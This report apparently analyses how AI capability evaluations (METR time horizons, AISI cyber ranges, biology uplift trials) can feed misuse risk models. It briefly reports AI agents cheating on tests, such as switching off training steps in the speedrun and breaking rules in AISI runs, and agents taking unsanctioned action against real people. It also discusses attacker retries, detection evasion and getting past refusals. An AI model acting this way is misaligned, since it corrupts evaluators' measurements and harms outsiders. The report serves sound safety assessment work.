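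Requests that are impossible to fulfil as the researcher worded them can explain why the 50% and 80% horizons behave so differently. Suppose one request in ten is impossible. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent then has to succeed on 89% of the rest. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's first suite, this would cut the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about 8, but the 50% horizon only from 289 minutes to about 197. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Naam adjusts for such requests and finds that his conclusions hardly change, but an 80% horizon is so sensitive to their share that a small mistake in the adjustment could matter a lot.

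Naam's figures therefore support a large discount on the length of test horizons, but they are much weaker evidence that real capability is growing slowly. His argument about growth would be stronger if the 50% horizon on real work also grew more slowly than the one on tests, with the mix of tasks held fixed. There is some reason to expect this for certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

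AI could also speed up research a lot even if its time horizons on real work are short, because a researcher can run several agents at once, discard the failures and correct the near misses. METR attributed most of the faster progress at Anthropic to AI, though Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured this progress by scores on well-specified tests. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

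### Tasks that need judgement

OpenAI's success rates cover the work that researchers choose to delegate, and researchers rarely delegate decisions about what to do. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. According to iXBT, OpenAI staff credit people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent.

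METR's November update tested judgement more directly, with tasks that involved designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Press accounts disagree on whether METR's staff found any of the designs useful. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, they found none. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence that the model can't produce a useful design, unless it made many attempts. If METR had scored ten designs, a model that produced a useful one a quarter of the time would still have had about a 6% chance of producing none. The result would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often METR's staff find a colleague's design useful.

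Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that resembles the part of research where someone reads a plausible proposal and decides whether its reasoning is sound. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same account, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

These results are a reason to treat judgement as a separate factor in a model of the research pathway. If people still have to choose every experiment, faster coding shortens only the rest of the work. Suppose choosing and interpreting experiments takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 37% of its former time, so it goes about 2.7 times as fast.

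### Comparing costs instead of hours

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and AI agents produce the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers wages, the cost of running the AI and the computing used for experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test.

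METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a particular language model as fast as possible, to estimate how much work it takes to speed up training. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

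The agents started from a highly optimised version from March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. By METR's estimate of human costs, spending $10,000 on human work would yield a gain of about 4%.

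In an invented example, an agent gains 1% for $1,000 but only 1.2% for $3,000. Its expenditure horizon is $3,000, because a person would also gain 1.2% for that amount. The agent is cheaper at first, but beyond $3,000, further spending on it gains less than the same money spent on human work. If human work actually cost $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon would drop to $1,000, so an error in the estimated cost of human work directly changes the horizon.

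The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but found many of them unoriginal. The agents also tried to cheat, such as by switching off parts of training just before the finish. METR estimates the total human effort in the speedrun at $250,000, so even the highest horizon is only about 1% of that amount.

The study is closer to real research than most tests because people have worked on the same problem for two years and failed ideas count towards the cost. But software can still check every result, and the agents worked alone. METR expects that people who use AI wisely could outperform both people and AI working alone, though in some of its earlier work people did worse with AI than without it. The Decoder notes that the paper leaves out newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The low horizons are evidence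 about what earlier agents could do by themselves, so a modeller should not use them to measure AI's current contribution to research.

### Applying a discount

A modeller can adjust a risk model for real work by shortening the time horizon before calculating the chance of success. The company data suggest roughly how much to shorten it. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% test horizon of at least 16 hours is at least seven times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures, and the ratio at 80% is about 15. These ratios compare different models, so a modeller should try a range of discounts, including one well below seven in case much of the gap comes from the human times.

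Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the fitted curve gives it a 56% chance of success on an eight-hour test task. Dividing the horizon by seven and keeping the slope lowers that chance to 29%. The lower figure is the better starting point for an office task that an agent must get right on the first attempt, with nobody checking or correcting the work.

An attack can require a different discount from office work, even if it takes a person just as long. Many of the reasons reviewers reject office work do not apply to an attacker. A program that breaks into a computer doesn't have to be tidy or easy for colleagues to maintain, and the attacker learns immediately whether it worked. The attacker can also try again. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance per attempt against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. Its first attempt succeeds 30% of the time, about the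 same as in the office example, but after five attempts it has succeeded against 49% of targets. A modeller who applied only the office discount would set the factor much too low.

Retries help less when mistakes have consequences. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the agent in this example succeeds against only about 37% of targets. In a laboratory, one spoiled culture can set a novice back weeks, so a budget may allow only one or two attempts. The modeller should set the discount separately for each step, based on the consequences of a failure and the number of attempts the attacker can make.

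## Measuring cyber capability

Cyber tests can be fairly realistic, because an evaluator can build a computer network and let an AI system attack it without harming anyone. This table lists the main kinds of test, from least to most realistic:

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Factor it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Answer questions about security | Number of people who know enough to try, but only weakly |
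| Isolated challenges (Cybench) | Break one small system to retrieve a hidden text | Chance of success at a single technical step |
| Real flaws with a money value (BountyBench) | Find, exploit or repair flaws in real software | Chance of finding a usable flaw, and roughly what it is worth |
| Cyber ranges | Carry out a long attack on a simulated network | Chance that an attack works once the attacker is inside, and what an attempt costs |
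| Tests against active defenders | Do the same while people or software respond | Chance of finishing before the defenders step in |

A model can describe every common weakness in web software and still be unable to exploit one, so question sets are weak evidence of whether it can carry out any step of an attack. Isolated challenges test the skill directly, but the best models have fewer and fewer left to solve. OpenAI's models solved 27% of the company's challenges in August 2025 and 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

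BountyBench uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and about $30,000. These rewards may be far less than the damage an attacker could do with the flaws. Tests of repair also matter, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have already fixed. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*.

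### The UK institute's cyber time horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a cyber time horizon from isolated challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method, which resembles METR's. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

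In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the faster rate.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar trend using its own tasks and ten security professionals. The 50% horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

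Two models then exceeded AISI's trend. Doubling every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the trend would have reached about 45 minutes after seven months. By May 2026, about seven months later, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of more than eight hours in every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

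AISI can't say how long the newest models' time horizons are, because its longest task takes experts only 12 hours. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A risk model can use the February doubling time as a record of past growth, but for the newest models the suite gives little more than a lower bound on the horizon.

### A 32-step attack

Isolated challenges don't test whether a model can link many steps together, so AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It is a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average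 of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

Six out of ten looks twice as good as three out of ten, but ten runs are too few to establish that. A 95% interval contains every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. One standard way to find it (the Wilson interval) is to keep each rate for which:

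|observed share − true rate| ≤ 1.96 × √(true rate × (1 − true rate) / number of runs)

For 3 successes in 10, a true rate of 60% is just inside the 95% interval, because it differs from the observed 30% by 0.30 and the largest difference allowed is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.304. The lowest rate inside the interval is about 11%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%. Every rate between 31% and 60% is compatible with both results.

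Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, so it is better to compare the two versions directly. If the versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

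Some other evidence suggests that the newer version is better. It completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version got stuck. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This result does not settle the dispute Epoch AI describes, in which sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's importance.

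A small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete the range 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to complete it 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but this helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to nearly solved within months. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

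The same tests help estimate how many actors could use a capability. Models whose weights anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. Attackers can run these open models without the developer's monitoring, so the lag is a rough estimate of how long a company's access controls can restrict a new ability. The estimate may not hold for the latest abilities, since AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

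### A hardened network

Success on The Last Ones was limited evidence because the network was weakly defended and its designers had planted a route through it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security controls and no planted route. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

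AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated fault cut one run short.

Here a dozen runs are enough to show a difference. The 95% interval for the success rate after 12 successes in 12 runs starts at about 76%. If two equally capable models had three failures between them, over three runs of the first and twelve of the second, all three failures would fall on the first model by chance only once in 455 times.

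The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. These prices help estimate how many attempts each actor could make. With $10,000 and access to a version without safeguards, a criminal group could pay for about 60 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

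But the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. In a post quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the network the models attacked, since better tools or a larger budget could only have helped, but the findings don't give a lower bound on success against the network AISI meant to build. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

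### What moves the score

The token budget is one of the largest influences on measured cyber capability. AISI's range runs used up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the end. The Decoder reports that a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At the same price per token, reaching the limit in the horizon tests would cost about $2. AISI keeps that limit low so that models remain comparable over time, which is reasonable for measuring a trend but less so for setting the chance of success in an attack model, because even an attacker with little money can spend more than $2.

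Evaluators also usually switch off safeguards, which is the right choice if the risk model has a separate factor for them. Multiplying a score from tests with refusals switched on by the chance of getting past the refusals would count the safeguards twice. The safeguard factor needs a new value for each model. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

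Hints also raise scores. Evaluators can run Cybench with each puzzle broken into guided questions, or run BountyBench with more or less information about the flaw. Even without an explicit hint, every isolated challenge has a solution, as did The Last Ones, so a model that keeps trying is not wasting its effort on a system with no way in, whereas a real attacker might be. Zero Energy had no planted route, so its result is better evidence about an attacker who does not know whether the target has a weakness.

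Some successful runs may not show the intended skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules or took unintended shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs. If a model passed 60 out of 100 runs but cheated in 12 of those passes, excluding them would lower its score from 60% to 48%. Internet access can make the problem worse. In July, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one AISI challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

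The lack of defenders probably matters most. The Last Ones has none, so a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to alerts. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% risk of an alarm that ended the attack, only 19% of attacks would get through all of them undetected. A model that completed the undefended range 60% of the time would then succeed about 12% of the time.

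That 5% is invented, and there is little evidence for a real figure. The nearest published measurement is in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the firm's isolated challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. A modeller who raised the estimate for every step of an attack in line with the exploitation scores would have overestimated the improvement in evasion.

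### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

High is one of two relevant cyber levels in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level could help with work ranging from complex intrusions to developing exploits for unknown flaws. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

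GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second set from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. On this set, GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

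OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These observations are closer to the first condition than any benchmark score, but they cover only a handful of cases and don't give a success rate.

The rest was judgement, because neither condition has a pass mark and nobody has fixed how many systems count as "many". One browser and one operating system are not many, so OpenAI had to infer that the model could do the same to other critical systems. It also had to decide whether an assessment led by experts showed what the model could do without people. OpenAI presents its conclusion as an overall reading of the evidence, which seems fair, but another company could have rated the model only High on the same results.

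Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Both accounts can be right if "hardened", which has no agreed definition, is used differently in each. AISI's December result is not conclusive because of the setup error, but it is more direct evidence on the second condition than anything OpenAI described in September, since GPT-6 Astra was given a single objective and devised its own attack on a hardened network.

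The level itself is a poor input for a risk model because it combines several measurements and a judgement into one word, and the modeller needs each measurement separately to set different factors. The announcement is more useful as a list of existing tests.

### One hardened target and many weak ones

Running Zero Energy twelve times shows how consistently GPT-6.2 Astra can break into that network, but not what share of hardened networks it could break into, because the sample contains only one. If Zero Energy were a random draw from hardened networks, one success in one would give a 95% interval of about 21% to 100% for that share. However, it is not a random draw. It is small, has no real users, and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services.

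An attacker who wants a particular company's research must also break into its network and avoid its security team, and neither range measured those abilities. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

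The evidence about weak targets is stronger, because an attacker who only wants money can choose among thousands of firms and ignore failed attempts. With access to 200 networks as weak as The Last Ones and a 30% success rate, such an attacker could expect about 60 takeovers. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live business networks. Real organisations also have accidental security mistakes. In a separate experiment, AISI found that a model could uncover a five-step route through a misconfigured cloud system for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed that route.

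A cyber risk model should therefore use separate success rates for weak and hardened targets. The rate for weak networks can start from the cyber range results, multiplied by the chance that the attacker gets in at all. For a defended network with a working security team, the modeller still has to rely mostly on expert estimates and should give them a wide interval.

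## Measuring biological capability

An evaluator can let an AI system attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, and know within hours whether it took over. Biology has no equivalent. Most ideas in biology need a physical experiment to check them, and each experiment is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Software often can't score the results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) lists failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations among the usual outputs of a wet lab, where people experiment on biological samples.

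Much of the skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't easily write it down. Nobody can ethically test the dangerous outcome itself, so every biological evaluation uses a stand-in, such as a written question, a plan on paper or a harmless laboratory task.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | How it saturates |
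|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and troubleshooting tests | Whether a model answers an expert's question correctly | Models outscore the experts |
| Agents using design software | Whether a model can finish a biological task on a computer by itself | Agents match the experts, while the physical steps remain untested |
| Expert red-teaming | How useful specialists find the model when they try to plan an attack with it | Ratings reach the top of the scale, or the model outgrows its reviewers |
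| Controlled trials | What people achieve with AI, compared with similar people without it | Success rates near 0% or 100% hide differences between the groups |

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts scored 21.1% on the questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by an organiser of a later laboratory trial. The organiser explains that a low score helped to rule out a risk while models did worse than experts, but a high score does not establish the risk, because a model can answer an expert's question well and still be of little use to a beginner.

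Models came close to the maximum on parts of LAB-Bench, an older set of biology research tasks, so *LABBench2* (2026) replaces it with more than 1,900 harder tasks. In *LabBench*, a separate test with a similar name, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The test is far from saturated, partly because its writers reworked any task that a model passed trivially. The criteria also follow what the laboratory decided, so a different but equally good choice could lose marks.

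Agent tests give the model software tools and a task that needs both biology and programming. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models already match or exceed experts. In the same paper, a small OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. This is only one demonstration, but it suggests that robots could do some of the manual lab work that now holds novices back. The benchmark scores exclude tasks that a model refused, so they could be too high or too low, as could OpenAI's own success rates, which exclude uncertain tasks.

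In expert red-teaming, specialists develop attack scenarios with the model and rate how much it helps. Anthropic's panel rates this help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's) and rates the scenario's feasibility on a second scale. These ratings cover a whole plan, which no question set does, but they are experts' opinions of the uplift, and there is no comparison group working without the model.

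Controlled trials do compare people with and without AI, but most have tested only work done on a computer. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the resulting uplift as 2.53x for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70x for Claude Sonnet 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from only 5% to 17%. Novices with AI were still usually wrong, which matters if a project needs many correct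 decisions in a row.

### The trial with 153 novices

The strongest evidence about physical work comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site calls it the largest and longest of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Participants worked alone, received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials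 from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The study had five tasks. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) formed a core series that models how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
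|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

No single task showed a significant difference either, but the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's success rate at growing cells was significantly higher, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of all participants, because dropping people after random assignment can make the two groups less comparable.

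The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model pools the tasks to predict the uplift on a similar task that was not in the trial, and it gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The estimate's upper limit equals the one for the main outcome only by coincidence, because the two calculations are different.

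### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main result is very sensitive to chance. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, was 73%. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would have required more than 300 people in each group.

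But the trial can exclude a large effect. Four successes in 77 are compatible with true rates of about 2% to 13%, by the same method as for the cyber ranges. That is well below the 27% that experts and superforecasters had predicted for the AI group, and the 40% the team had planned the trial around. So under these conditions, mid-2025 models did not enable a substantial share of novices to do this work within eight weeks. The trial is compatible with both no uplift and a doubling, so a modeller who enters an uplift factor of 1.0 because the result was "not significant" ignores the possibility of a doubling.

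The statistical model directly estimated the uplift for the whole sequence of three core tasks at 1.32x, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is the better input for a factor that covers all three. A modeller should not instead apply 1.42 to each task and multiply, which would give 2.9x.

### Why the written tests did not predict this

Models that outscored most virologists on written tests hardly helped beginners with laboratory work. One explanation is that the beginners lacked tacit skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI heavily but find it less helpful in the laboratory. One result counts against the tacit-skill explanation, because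 beginners did much better than expected at growing cells, the task that seemed to depend most on such skill.

Another explanation is that novices don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Experts write the test questions in the vocabulary of the field. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a problem. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use of the same kind would probably not have helped.

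The third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the physical lab work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that the lab work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the lab work itself was up to 41%.

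This seems the most important of the three because better models can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes on this task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. It also covers only one of the three tasks, and a reanalysis of transcripts can't replace a new trial.

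### Trials with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, and the existing trials assess written plans. Anthropic had participants plan catastrophic biological scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and credible enough to carry out.

The delay is hard to avoid. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds the same problem in medicine, where the median randomised trial tests a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and LAB-Bench an estimated $2.9 million. The organiser who wrote METR's post proposes a new trial about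 every six months to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. Until then, modellers have a careful measurement only of models more than a year old, and rely on indirect evidence for current ones.

### How developers decide

Developers can't wait a year for a trial before each release, so they have mostly asked whether they can rule a danger out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help people with basic training create known threats. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Two months earlier, Anthropic could not rule out a similar level of uplift for Claude Opus 4 and released it with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

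Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, use two levels. The one for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, gives these definitions and evidence:

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | People with a basic technical background | A well-resourced team |
| What the model adds | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | A substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones |
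| Main evidence | Long virology tasks for agents, the VCT, and a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening | Expert red-teaming, a planning exercise, and two design tests, one of them against 57 human specialists |
| Decision on Mythos 5.1 | Treated as having the capability | Not crossed |

The CB-1 decision depends less on the tests than it appears to from the table. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 because the model is generally more capable than predecessors it already treated that way. This is a sensible rule for choosing safeguards, but a model treated as CB-1 could provide a small uplift or a large one, so the label can't be used to set the value of a factor in a risk model.

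Human judgement decided the CB-2 assessment. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Reviewers found few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, and errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Such ratings are noisy. Of three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

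The planning exercise is harder to reconcile with the decision. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell these teams from the others, and one of the generalist teams beat a specialist team on every measure. That looks a lot like a model substituting for scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But there were only five teams, none worked without the model, and a defensive plan on paper is much less than a working weapon. Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable on this evidence, but not by a wide margin. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had already called the same decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and warned that without safeguards the model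 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors.

### Which factors the evidence informs

Biological tests can inform a misuse model's estimates of how many people are capable of an attempt and how likely they are to succeed at a given stage. Suppose 100 novices with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks attempted the trial's three core tasks. At the internet-only rate, about seven would finish. With mid-2025 models, the estimate is about nine, and the interval for the uplift gives a range of about five to sixteen. For current models, a modeller should extend the upper end of that range, using judgement to decide how far.

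These numbers are about beginners. People with some training may be closer to succeeding, and they are better at catching a model's mistakes. METR warns in its post that trials of expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

The evidence does not settle most of the other factors. Hong and colleagues excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. No trial so far has covered the production of a dangerous agent in quantity, its release or its spread through a population. If one of these is the hard step, a large uplift in laboratory skill would raise the overall risk only a little. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to expect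 something like this, since they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

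## Checking that a test found what the model can do

If a model solves a test task without cheating, it can do that task, but if it fails, the fault may lie with the test. The scaffold may have withheld information the model needed, the budget may have run out, the scoring software may have rejected a correct answer, or the model may have refused. A raw score is therefore usually a lower bound on ability. Elicitation tries to move that bound closer to the true value by finding the prompts, tools, budget and tuning that bring out the model's full ability.

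Other errors push the score above the model's ability. The developer may have trained the model on the test items, or run the test repeatedly and kept the version that scored best. McGregor and colleagues found that developers can run WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, as often as they like. Scoring software can also accept a wrong answer, and a model can find the answer key. An evaluator who looks only for reasons the model failed will correct the errors that lower the score but not those that raise it.

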